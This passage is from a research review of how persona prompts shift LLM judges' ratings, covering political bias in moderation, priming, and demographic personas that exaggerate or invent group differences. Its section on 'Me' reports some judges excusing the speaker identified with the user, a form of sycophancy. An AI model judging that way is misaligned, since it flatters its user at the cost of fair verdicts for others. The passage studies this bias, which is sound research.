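The effect was somewhat larger in one of its experiments. The researchers took twenty personas from each economic extreme and added an explicit left-wing or right-wing label to each description. On the tweets, average kappa was 0.859 among right-wing personas and 0.849 among left-wing ones, but 0.807 between the two groups. On the memes, the labels made little difference.

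Memorization is unlikely to be the main reason the effect is weak. IDEFICS-3 was 90.8% accurate on the memes in the earlier study but only about 61% accurate on unseen memes in the later one, so many of the earlier memes were probably in its training data, and a persona is unlikely to change a label the model has memorized. But when Civelli and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment on memes whose labels were not public, the gap was even smaller (0.831 and 0.828).

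### Strong opinions on a questionnaire, smaller changes in moderation

More recent models show a similar difference between stated politics and moderation. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. On an economic scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 without a persona, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics.

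In hate-speech detection, the same kinds of persona had a smaller effect. The researchers measured the average probability that a judge gave to the label "hate" across a test set, and how much each part of the prompt changed it. The political role and its wording contributed a standard deviation of at most 0.13. The wording of the task instructions contributed 0.06 to 0.10 in every model except the smallest, where it contributed 0.22.

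This is small compared with the changes on the questionnaire, but it might still matter to a moderator. In the most affected case, changing the persona typically moved the average probability about 13 percentage points from its overall mean. The measure also combined attacks on ten groups, including women, Muslims and Christians. If a persona made the judge stricter about attacks on Christians and more lenient about attacks on Muslims, the changes could cancel out. The experiment therefore does not contradict the partisan bias that Civelli and colleagues found.

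Political personas did more damage in a second task, where the judge had to decide whether the sentiment toward a topic was positive or negative. Averaged across models and topics, ideological personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points, while centrist ones lowered it by less than 3. Debevc and colleagues suggest that a strong political role draws the judge toward that role's opinion of the issue. This would lead to errors because the correct label depends on the sentiment already expressed toward the topic, not on the role's opinion. The task covered only 30 topics, so the exact losses may not carry over to other material.

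Models also fail to adopt some political identities. The authoritarian-left persona moved 74% of economic answers to the left but only 48% of social answers in the authoritarian direction, where chance would give 50%. These figures leave out the smallest model, which answered at chance. In this role, Gemma 3 27B rejected harsh retribution in favor of rehabilitation. Refusals don't explain the failure, because the models almost never refused to answer. Somebody who adds an authoritarian-left judge to a moderation system may therefore get a libertarian-left one.

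Civelli and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting personas according to the answers they produced. But Debevc and colleagues found that giving a model the questionnaire once doesn't reliably measure its position, because the result changes with the language, wording and answer format. Some personas were therefore probably placed in their corner partly by chance. If so, the corners were less politically distinct than they appeared, and the measured differences in moderation may be smaller than the true ones.

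### Personality and the influence of earlier documents

Research on assigned personalities has concentrated on a different bias, called threshold priming. When people grade a series of documents, the quality of the first few can influence how they grade the rest. A mediocre page looks better after several useless ones than after several excellent ones. Language models show the same bias when they grade documents in batches.

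In the year before *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simulated personality could reduce it. They took a set of documents of middling relevance and had the judge grade them twice, once after a run of irrelevant documents and once after a run of highly relevant ones. The priming effect is the difference between the two average grades for the same documents:

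Δ = | average grade after relevant documents − average grade after irrelevant documents |

Suppose the middling documents average 2.1 after the irrelevant run and 1.6 after the relevant one. Then Δ is 0.5, and a judge with no priming would have a Δ of 0.

The judges were GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, all several generations old. Another model wrote instructions for a high and a low version of each Big Five trait. For each personality, the researchers tried eight combinations of batch length and document relevance, and counted how many gave a lower Δ than the prompt with no personality.

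| Personality | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Low openness | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| High conscientiousness | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| High agreeableness | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Low agreeableness | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| High neuroticism | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
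| Low neuroticism | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The table leaves out extraversion. High extraversion helped Llama-3-70B in five of eight combinations, but otherwise neither high nor low extraversion helped any judge in more than half. Chen and colleagues single out high openness and low neuroticism as consistently helpful. Low neuroticism helped all three judges more often than not, but high openness helped GPT-3.5-turbo in only two of eight combinations.

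The best personality also depended on the kind of search. With GPT-3.5-turbo, high neuroticism reduced priming in seven of eight combinations for exploratory searches, but in only two when the user was looking for a known item. Low neuroticism helped the same judge in six combinations for known items and in seven for searches that refine earlier results. The researchers' explanation is that a neurotic persona is cautious and attentive to detail, which suits exploration, while an emotionally stable one suits factual searches.

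The researchers' explanations could account for opposite results. They say high conscientiousness helped GPT-3.5-turbo by keeping it to the grading criteria, while low conscientiousness helped the Llama models by making them more flexible. For Llama-3-8B, both high and low levels of neuroticism, openness and agreeableness reduced priming in most combinations. Across all ten personalities, this judge improved in 60 of 80 comparisons, while GPT-3.5-turbo improved in only 27. Adding instructions may therefore matter more than which trait they describe. Testing a control paragraph of the same length that describes no personality would help settle this.

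A lower Δ doesn't necessarily mean better grades. A judge that gave every document a 2 would show no priming effect but would be useless. Chen and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so some personalities may have reduced priming by making the judge pay less attention to differences between documents. Grading each document in a separate prompt would also avoid this bias, because the judge would not see the earlier documents, but it costs more.

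### When one speaker is called "Me"

Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, studied point of view in arguments between Wikipedia editors. They replaced one speaker's username with "Me" and left every comment unchanged. "Me" refers to the person presenting the conversation, and nothing in the prompts tells the judge who it is or whose side to take. The results therefore don't show whether taking a different side changes a judge's verdict.

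Each conversation ended with a single personal attack. Four judges (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4.1-mini) answered three questions about each conversation: whether it ended in an attack, who made the attack, and whose behavior was more problematic. Half of the tests left out the final comment, so the judge had to infer what happened from the earlier exchanges. The table shows how often the judges detected the attack or chose the person who made it.

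| Question | No "Me" | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behavior was worse? (attack shown) | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| Whose behavior was worse? (attack removed) | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% |
| Who made the attack? (attack shown) | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Who made the attack? (attack removed) | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| Was there an attack? (attack shown) | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
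| Was there an attack? (attack removed) | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% |

Changing who was "Me" shifted blame by 12 points when the attack was visible and 16.5 points when it was not, but changed attack detection by about a point at most. This makes sense because a judge can say whether an attack occurred without accusing anyone in particular. Even when the attack was visible and the judges correctly detected it, they blamed the attacker less often if the attacker was "Me" (57.7%, compared with 67.7%), so missed attacks don't fully explain the shift in blame.

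Part of the 12 to 16.5 points comes from the list of possible answers. In a conversation between two people, a judge that avoids blaming "Me" will choose the attacker whenever the other person is "Me". Farzi and colleagues found that calling a speaker other than the attacker "Me" raised accuracy in identifying the attacker by 13.1 points with two speakers but lowered it by 0.7 points with six. The fall in blame when the attacker is "Me", 8.2 or 9.9 points, is a better measure of the bias.

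That average also combines judges that responded very differently. With the attack visible, calling the attacker "Me" lowered blame by 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 3.1 for Mistral-7B and 2.1 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini also hardly moved when the attack was removed. The bias is real in some small open-weight models, but these results don't show that it is large in stronger ones.

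The researchers also report that 40.6% of initially correct blame verdicts became wrong when the attacker was "Me" and the attack was removed. Some of these reversals were probably random, since the judges sampled their answers. In the same conditions, 17.1% of correct attack detections were also reversed, even though the overall detection rate hardly changed.

Farzi and colleagues relate the effect to sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user, since "Me" in a prompt usually means the person who wrote it. A persona prompt would use "you", as in "You are the editor who wrote the final comment". The judge might excuse that editor in the same way, but the experiment did not test this. Anyone who uses a judge on complaints or incident reports can guard against the effect by replacing "I" and "Me" with neutral names before asking who was at fault.

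### Characters that come from training

Researchers can run the same judge without a persona prompt, but this doesn't remove the tendencies the model acquired in training, some of which may be political. Without a persona, the larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested leaned toward the libertarian left on the questionnaire.

Telling Gemma 3 27B to be a centrist mostly made its opinions milder without changing their direction. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 61% of economic items without a persona and on 21% as a centrist. But 64% of its economic answers and 71% of its social answers still pointed toward the libertarian left, compared with 71% and 70% without a persona. Questionnaire answers track moderation only loosely, so this doesn't prove that a judge without a persona moderates with a left-wing bias, but it does mean that "no persona" should not be treated as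 politically neutral.

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The judge's character affected its scores. Judges favored stories from their own character or model family only slightly, so favoritism can't explain much of the difference. Instead, the characters seem to have applied somewhat different standards to all the stories.

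Stories have no correct score, so a difference in scores doesn't show which character judges better. It also doesn't show whether training a character into a judge changes its verdicts more than describing the character in a prompt. A fair test would make two judges from one model, one trained to have the character and one only prompted with it. Both judges and the original model would score texts that people had already graded. The test would also need a third judge, made from the same model with the same amount of training but without the character, because additional training can change scores for reasons unrelated to identity.

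## Does a demographic persona bring a judge closer to the group it names?

The prompt "You are a Black woman" is supposed to make a judge rate a comment roughly as Black women would. Researchers can check whether it does by comparing the judge's rating with Black women's ratings of the same comment. The experiments on political personas had no such human ratings to compare with.

In the most detailed check so far, Occhipinti and colleagues found that personas made almost no difference, on average, to how well instruction-tuned models matched the groups the personas named. The match improved slightly for some groups and worsened for others, with the largest losses for Black raters on offensiveness. Where personas did improve the match, they often seem to have corrected an error the judge was making about everyone.

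### Measuring the distance between a judge and a group

The study covers 12 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven came in two versions, a base model trained only to continue text and an instruction-tuned model also trained to follow requests. The twelfth was available only in an instruction-tuned version, which makes 23 judges in total.

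The judges rated 1,992 tweets for intimacy, 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness and 3,718 workplace emails for politeness, all on a five-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were known. They report 43,402 human judgments in total, about six per text, but their counts for the three tasks add up to 47,740.

Their measure is the earth mover's distance (EMD), which is the least work needed to turn one label distribution into another. Moving all of the probability by one point on the scale costs 1, and moving half of it by two points also costs 1. For a scale with K points, there is a simple formula:

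EMD(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P_K−1 − Q_K−1|

Here p is the judge's distribution, q is the group's, and P₂ is the share of the judge's probability on the two lowest points. The researchers convert the distance into a similarity score, s, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two distributions sit at opposite ends of the scale:

s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

The conditioning effect, Δs, is the change in s that the persona produces.

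For example, four men and four women rated the angry comment, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Their distribution over ratings 1 to 5 is therefore (0.5, 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25). Llama 3.1 70B gave (0, 0.07, 0.40, 0.52, 0.01) without a persona and (0.84, 0.13, 0.02, 0.01, 0) with a woman persona.

| Share of ratings at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | |
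| Judge without persona | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 | |
| Gap from women | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| Judge as a woman | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | |
| Gap from women | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

Dividing each distance by 4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an s of about 0.64 without the persona and 0.67 with it, so Δs is roughly +0.04. For the men, who gave two 2s and two 3s, the distance falls from 0.97 to 0.35 when the judge answers as a man, and s rises from about 0.76 to 0.91.

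By this measure, both personas brought the judge closer to the group they named, but only the male persona produced ratings similar to its group's. The female persona moved the judge's average from 3.5 to 1.2, further than before from the women's average of 2.5. It also left almost no probability on the top rating, which one of the four women chose. The distance still fell, mainly because two of the women had given the lowest rating.

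The score also favors judges that spread their probability evenly across the options. A judge that ignored the comment and gave every option 20% would score 0.85 against the women's ratings, well above Llama with or without the persona. Base models come close to this because they spread their probability far more evenly than instruction-tuned models. The researchers therefore repeated their comparisons with a second measure, mode accuracy, which counts only how often the judge's most likely option is also the group's most common rating.

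### Whom a judge matches without a persona

Without a persona, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White raters better than they matched Black or Asian raters. The average gap in s between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 equals misplacing an extra 19% of the judge's probability by one point.

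Part of this gap arises because some groups had fewer raters. Suppose half of Black raters and half of White raters would give a comment a 2, the rest would give it a 3, and a judge predicts exactly this split. If two White raters rate the comment and give it a 2 and a 3, the judge scores 1 for that group. If only one Black rater sees it, the judge's prediction is compared with a single rating and scores 0.875. Many texts in the study had only one Black or Asian rater.

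When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, the gaps for base models shrank a lot and a few reversed. The gaps also shrank for the instruction-tuned models, but every one still matched White raters better than Black raters. The closer match to White raters is therefore probably real in the models people use as judges, though its size is uncertain.

The other defaults are less stable. With the three tasks combined, every model was closest to raters with a college degree. But on offensiveness, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to raters with a high school education or less. Gender made almost no difference, and the best-matched age group varied by model and task.

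Earlier studies of closed models found a similar racial gap. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with individual raters, which avoids relying on group averages based on different numbers of people. On offensiveness, GPT-4o was 0.22 scale points further from Black raters than from White raters, and Claude was 0.19 points further. On politeness, the gaps were about 0.15 points. Neither model was significantly closer to men or to women. Both were further from older raters on offensiveness, by about 0.01 points per year of age, which would make the gap between 25-year-old and 65-year-old raters larger than the racial gap.

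Differences by race are also the most consistent across data sets. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with raters in five collections of offensive or hateful text. Only the gap between White and Black raters appeared in all five. Other gaps, such as the one between men and women, disappeared or reversed from one collection to the next.

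However, race and gender explained very little about whether a judge gave the same label as a particular rater. A statistical model with only race, gender and the data set as predictors had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means it explains nothing. This rose to 0.213 when Alipour and colleagues added other factors, mainly how much raters disagreed about the text, how readily the rater called things offensive, and how closely the rater agreed with their own group. The increase doesn't show that race is unimportant, because groups may differ in some of these factors. For example, if Black raters call more comments offensive, adjusting for that tendency removes some of the difference that a persona is meant to capture.

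These studies are also less independent than they look, because all of them used POPQUORN, a collection of ratings from a representative sample of Americans, for some or all of their tests. The offensiveness ratings cover the same 1,500 Reddit comments, so an oddity in those comments would affect several results.

### Who gains and who loses from a persona

Adding a persona improved 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. Mode accuracy also rose, so vague predictions alone don't explain the gain. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, personas helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged.

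Without personas, instruction-tuned models matched raters better than base models by 0.077. That lead was large enough that a typical base model with a persona was still a much worse match than a typical instruction-tuned model without one. Larger models also matched raters better than small ones, but they gained no more from personas.

For instruction-tuned models, the effect of personas varied by group. Personas slightly improved the match to White raters, men, and raters with a high school education or a college degree. They worsened it for Asian raters, women, raters with a graduate degree and, most of all, Black raters, for whom the match score fell by 0.033 across the three tasks.

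Occhipinti and colleagues summarize this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups. That description fits race well but education poorly, since the least educated raters gained and the most educated lost. Women are also not a minority here, as they make up about half of the raters.

Most of the harm was in offensiveness ratings. Telling an instruction-tuned judge that it was Black lowered its match to Black raters on offensiveness by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of its probability one point further from theirs. Asian and female personas each lowered the match to their own groups by 0.035. The largest drop was 0.087, for Black women (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.132). On intimacy, only the Black persona reliably lowered the match, by 0.018. On politeness, the match did not fall for any of these groups.

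### Comparing the shift with the real difference

A persona might make the judge match the group less closely because it moves the judge too far, in the wrong direction, or from a bad starting point. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared two quantities. The first is how far each group's average rating differed from the average of all raters, and the second is how far the persona moved the judge's average rating. The table gives both for instruction-tuned models on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.25 is one point on the original five-point scale.

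| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: persona shift | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: persona shift | Intimacy: real difference | Intimacy: persona shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 | +0.005 | −0.017 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 | +0.048 | +0.030 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 | −0.025 | +0.001 |
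| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 | −0.018 | −0.005 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 | +0.011 | +0.009 |

Black raters scored comments 0.052 above the average for offensiveness, and the Black persona raised the judges' scores by 0.080. This is stereotype amplification, because the persona exaggerates a real difference by about half. The amplification is clearer with the female persona, which raised the judges' scores by 0.039 even though women's ratings were almost exactly average (+0.003). White and male personas lowered offensiveness scores slightly in the researchers' own figures, although the researchers say the shift is upward whatever the group.

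But adding any line to a prompt can change a judge's ratings. Schäfer and colleagues tested this with placebo personas, which gave the judge irrelevant details such as a height, a zodiac sign or a house number. These sometimes changed GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings more than demographic personas did, although the changes followed no consistent pattern. Occhipinti and colleagues did not test placebo personas, so part of each shift in the table may have nothing to do with the group named.

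Subtracting one persona's shift from another's removes whatever the two have in common. The next table does this with the figures above.

| Comparison | Offensiveness: raters | Offensiveness: personas | Politeness: raters | Politeness: personas | Intimacy: raters | Intimacy: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.029 | −0.048 | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.036 | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.030 | +0.018 |
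| Women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 | −0.004 | −0.011 | +0.029 | +0.014 |

The exaggeration on offensiveness remains, and so does a difference between women and men that human raters did not show. Relative to the White persona, the Asian persona moved politeness ratings by almost exactly the right amount, although it had appeared to move them the wrong way. Black raters found emails more polite than White raters did, but the personas implied the opposite. On intimacy, the difference between the Black and White personas nearly matched the difference between Black and White raters.

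The personas therefore reflect some real differences, but a user can't tell in advance which ones.

### A correct shift can still make the match worse

Exaggeration doesn't fully explain the losses. Black men rated offensiveness 0.061 above the average, and telling a judge that it was a Black man raised its scores by 0.063, almost exactly the right amount. Yet its ratings matched those of Black men less closely than they did without the persona.

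The likely reason is that the judges already rated comments as more offensive than human raters did. Suppose the average rater gives a comment 1.9 out of 5 and Black men give it 2.1, but the judge starts at 2.4. A persona that correctly adds the 0.2 difference moves the judge to 2.6, further from both the average rater and the Black men it was told to represent. The results for the Black persona are consistent with this explanation. The persona raised scores by 0.080 and lowered s by 0.074, which suggests that almost all of the movement was away from Black raters.

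The judges had the same problem with Black women and also exaggerated the difference from the average. Black women's ratings were 0.061 above the average, the same as Black men's, but the persona raised the judges' scores by 0.104. The extra 0.041 is close to the difference the female persona produced on its own, so the judges seem to have added a false gender difference to a partly accurate racial one.

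The pattern was reversed for politeness. Without a persona, the judges gave emails an average score of 0.38, while human raters gave them 0.58 (about 2.5 and 3.3 on the original scale). Most personas raised the judges' scores, which brought them closer to the human ratings. But only 5 of the 11 personas that Occhipinti and colleagues examined moved the judges in the same direction that the named group differed from the average.

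Across judges and personas, larger upward shifts in scores went with a worse match to the group on offensiveness (a correlation of −0.93) and a better match on politeness (+0.75). A developer could get much of the politeness gain by adding a fixed amount to every score, without mentioning a group. A judge without a persona, with its average corrected in this way, would be a tougher and fairer baseline for any persona.

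The same reasoning applies to the base models. They also rated comments as too offensive, but most personas lowered their scores, which improved the match for every group. This weakens the researchers' suggestion that instruction tuning makes personas harmful to some groups, because the two kinds of model may differ mainly in whether a persona raises or lowers their scores. The difference in offensiveness ratings between the Black and White personas does give the suggestion some support. It was 0.075 in base models, close to the real difference of 0.070, and 0.106 in instruction-tuned ones.

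### How far to trust these results

Neither refusals nor the choice of measure explains the pattern. Instruction-tuned models put at least 99.7% of their next-word probability on the five answer options, and personas barely changed this for offensiveness ratings. Under mode accuracy, the effect kept the same direction for 14 of the 16 groups. The loss for Black raters also remained when the researchers randomly resampled raters and judges, and it was slightly larger with a differently worded persona.

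The small number of raters per text is a more serious limit. When only one Black rater has rated a text, the study compares the judge with that person rather than with a distribution. Averaging these comparisons over many texts can still show that a judge gives higher ratings than Black raters do, but not whether it reproduces the range of opinion among them, which was the reason for comparing distributions. Combining attributes leaves even fewer matching raters per text, so the researchers combined no more than two.

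All the texts were in English and came from public data sets, which the models may have seen in training. The study took the judges' verdicts from probabilities and didn't check them against written answers. It also included no closed models, so the losses may differ in the strongest current judges.

### Do other studies find a benefit?

Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, using a simpler measure, the gap between a judge's rating and the group's average rating. They tested nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Naming an ethnic group helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black and Asian raters would find a comment. It didn't help GPT-4 predict Black raters' offensiveness ratings, and it made both GPT models worse at predicting Black raters' politeness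 ratings.

The Black persona therefore did harm on a different task than in the newer study. One reason may be that Sun and colleagues asked the judge how a person from the group would rate the text, rather than telling it to be that person. Refusals may also have contributed. GPT-3.5 declined fairly often, especially when the prompt asked about offensiveness and named a group such as Black people, so its results may cover an unrepresentative set of comments.

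In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the demographic attributes in five data sets on five open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For four of the five models, no combination beat the prompt without a persona on politeness. Adding race lowered weighted kappa from 0.349 to 0.252 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.244 to 0.101 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that helped, and it helped only some models. It raised kappa from 0.205 to 0.256 for Qwen2.5-7B.

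Personas looked more useful for rating toxicity, where the best combination of attributes beat the baseline for four of the five models. Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.276 to 0.323 with sexual orientation and political affiliation. But eight attributes make 255 combinations, and the best of 255 prompts will often beat a single baseline by luck. On politeness, even the best of 31 combinations fell short of the baseline, so those failures are stronger evidence than the successes on toxicity.

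Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that one to three attributes work best and that the full set never helps. Chance may also account for part of this pattern. There are 56 ways to choose three attributes out of eight but only one way to choose all eight, so short profiles had many more opportunities to produce a high score. A fair test would choose the combination on one set of texts and measure it on another.

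Qwen's gain from race personas is consistent with the loss for Black raters. This study measured agreement across all raters, and nearly 80% of the offensiveness raters in POPQUORN are White. A persona that raised agreement with White raters could easily raise the overall score even if it lowered agreement with Black raters.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favorable recent evidence. Nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, predicted whether particular raters would find a text offensive. Telling the models a rater's demographics hardly changed their accuracy for individuals, which went from 58.7% to 58.9%. But it reduced the mean squared error between the average prediction for a group and the share of that group that found the text offensive, from 0.263 to 0.230. For all raters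 of a text together, the error fell more, from 0.191 to 0.132.

Wang and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that averaging cancels out individual quirks and reveals a small demographic signal. The improvement could also come from variation in the judge's answers, whether or not that variation reflects demographics. A judge given only the text has no information that distinguishes the raters, so its average answer is usually close to 0 or 1. Suppose 4 of 10 raters find a text offensive. A judge that answers "no" for all of them is off by 0.4, a squared error of 0.16. A judge that varies its answers with the profiles and answers "yes" for 3 of them has a squared error of 0.01, even if all 3 are people who were not offended. Irrelevant profiles might produce the same improvement, and the study had no placebo to rule this out.

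Other results in the study also point to a general correction. The judges estimated what share of all raters would be offended by each text, which shouldn't depend on who the current rater is. Without demographics, they predicted a share below 10% for 37.1% of the texts, but the actual share was that low for only 16.8%. With demographics, they predicted it for 26.9%. Mentioning a particular kind of person seems to have made the judges less certain that everybody would agree.

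The judges also predicted whether the text would offend the named rater more or less than average. Given only the demographics, they nearly always predicted no difference. They did better when the researchers made them reason about the rater's background first, and their answers then tracked overall differences between groups. They could also detect when a group reacted unusually to a particular text, though they beat chance by less than 4 percentage points.

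A demographic persona may not be able to bring a judge much closer to the group it names, because demographics explain little of the disagreement among raters. In the three data sets that Wang and colleagues used, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text, and in POPQUORN none explained more than 2.6%. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

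Demographic personas help even less when the judge is scored against the majority label. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, had four models label tweets as sexist or not, using personas based on the real raters, and compared the labels with the majority vote of six people. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, personas changed accuracy by no more than two points in English or Spanish, which is within the noise for samples of 326 and 366 tweets. The largest change was a drop from 64% to 58%, for Llama 3.3 70B in Spanish. Because the comparison was with the majority vote, these results don't show whether the personas' labels matched those of their own groups.

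### Thirty groups rating images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a data set of 1,000 AI-generated images with the requests that produced them. To avoid the shortage of minority raters, the researchers recruited similar numbers of people from 30 groups, defined by two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Most images received harm ratings from 20 to 30 people, on a scale from 0 to 4.

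They then prompted a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters to rate the images from the perspective of each group. The personas appeared to bring the judge's ratings much closer to those of the groups. The average Kendall's tau between the judge's ratings and the group's rose from 0.024, which is almost no relationship, to 0.23. The gains were similar for every ethnicity, including Black raters (0.009 to 0.217) and White raters (0.029 to 0.235). Adding example ratings to the prompt made no further difference on average.

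The two prompts differed in more than the persona. Only the prompt with the persona defined the scale, with 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe. The other prompt specified a score between 0 and 4 but not which end was harmful. A small model could easily have given high scores to some images because they were harmful and to others because they were safe, which would bring tau close to zero. The improvement may therefore come from the explanation of the scale, so the experiment can't be used to estimate the conditioning effect.

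Even with matching prompts, a higher tau wouldn't show that a persona had brought the judge closer to its own group in particular, because Rastogi and colleagues compared each persona only with that group. If the ratings made as a young Black woman matched those of older White men just as well, the persona would have made the judge better at rating images in general. The existing data could be used to check this by comparing every persona with all 30 groups.

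When DIVE asked people how harmful an image was to them personally, women gave an average rating of 1.08 and men 0.85, a difference of 0.058 when rescaled to a range of 0 to 1. Women and men hardly differed on the Reddit comments, but the female persona raised the offensiveness scores of instruction-tuned judges by 0.043 more than the male persona did. A shift of that size would reflect a stereotype on the Reddit comments, but would be slightly smaller than the difference between women's and men's ratings of DIVE's images.

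## Why do demographic personas produce stereotypes, and does wording help?

A demographic persona can misrepresent a group by exaggerating a real difference from other groups, by inventing one, or by making its members seem more alike than they are. Researchers have proposed several causes but have direct evidence for only some of them. Changing how a prompt introduces the persona can make a model's writing much less stereotyped. It is less clear that rewording brings a model judge's ratings closer to the group's. The largest gains in matching those ratings so far come from methods that also learn from the group's real ratings.

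### Testing for exaggeration, invention and flattening

One test for exaggeration is to divide the gap between two personas' average ratings by the gap between the average ratings of the real groups. For Black and White personas rating offensiveness, this ratio is about 1.5 based on figures from Occhipinti and colleagues, so the personas exaggerated the real gap by about half.

This ratio is useless when the real gap is close to zero, as it was for women and men. The researcher then has to check whether there are enough human ratings to rule out a gap as large as the personas'. With only a few raters, the sample may miss a real difference, making the personas' gap look false. Personas can also disagree about the wrong things. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found a weak or negative correlation between disagreement among personas and disagreement among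 the matching groups of people on political opinions, moral reasoning and the likability of websites.

Testing for flattening means comparing the spread of the judge's answers with the spread of the group's ratings of the same text, because averages can't show it.

Some studies, such as *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), use a measure that combines these faults:

share explained by group = variance between group averages / total variance

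Group membership usually explains only a small share of the variation in people's answers, because members of a group differ from one another far more than groups do. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, calculated this share for real and simulated answers to two large surveys of social attitudes and values. In one example, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and the stronger ones stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

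A rise from 1.5% to 67% could come from exaggerating the gaps between groups, flattening the variation within them, or both. If variation within groups stayed realistic, the gaps would have to grow more than elevenfold to produce that rise. A fourfold increase would raise the share only to about 20%. Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured the gaps directly and found that the models had inflated them two to four times, so flattening probably accounts for much of the rest. In up to 41% of cases on the international survey, the models also invented differences between groups where real people showed none. These were opinions about society, though, and a judge rating a specific text has more to go on than the persona.

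### Insiders, outsiders and models

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that these faults come from how models are trained. Online text rarely states its author's race or disability, and when it mentions a group, the author may well be an outsider. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore reproduce what sighted people write about blindness, which the researchers call misportrayal. They also argue that training rewards the most likely answer, which flattens groups by hiding the variety within them.

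They tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models (Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4) answered the same questions from the perspective of each identity. They collected 100 responses per identity from each source and used six measures to see whether a model's answers were closer to those of group members or to outsiders' imitations.

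One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Across 24 combinations of model and measure, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers in 23 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, they were closer to outsiders' answers in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border.

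The researchers found no misportrayal in the tasks closest to judging, which included explaining whether a message was toxic. In those tasks, neither the personas nor people's real identities made much difference. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone using a model as a judge, but the toxicity test had only three messages. Occhipinti and colleagues used 1,500 comments and did find distorted ratings.

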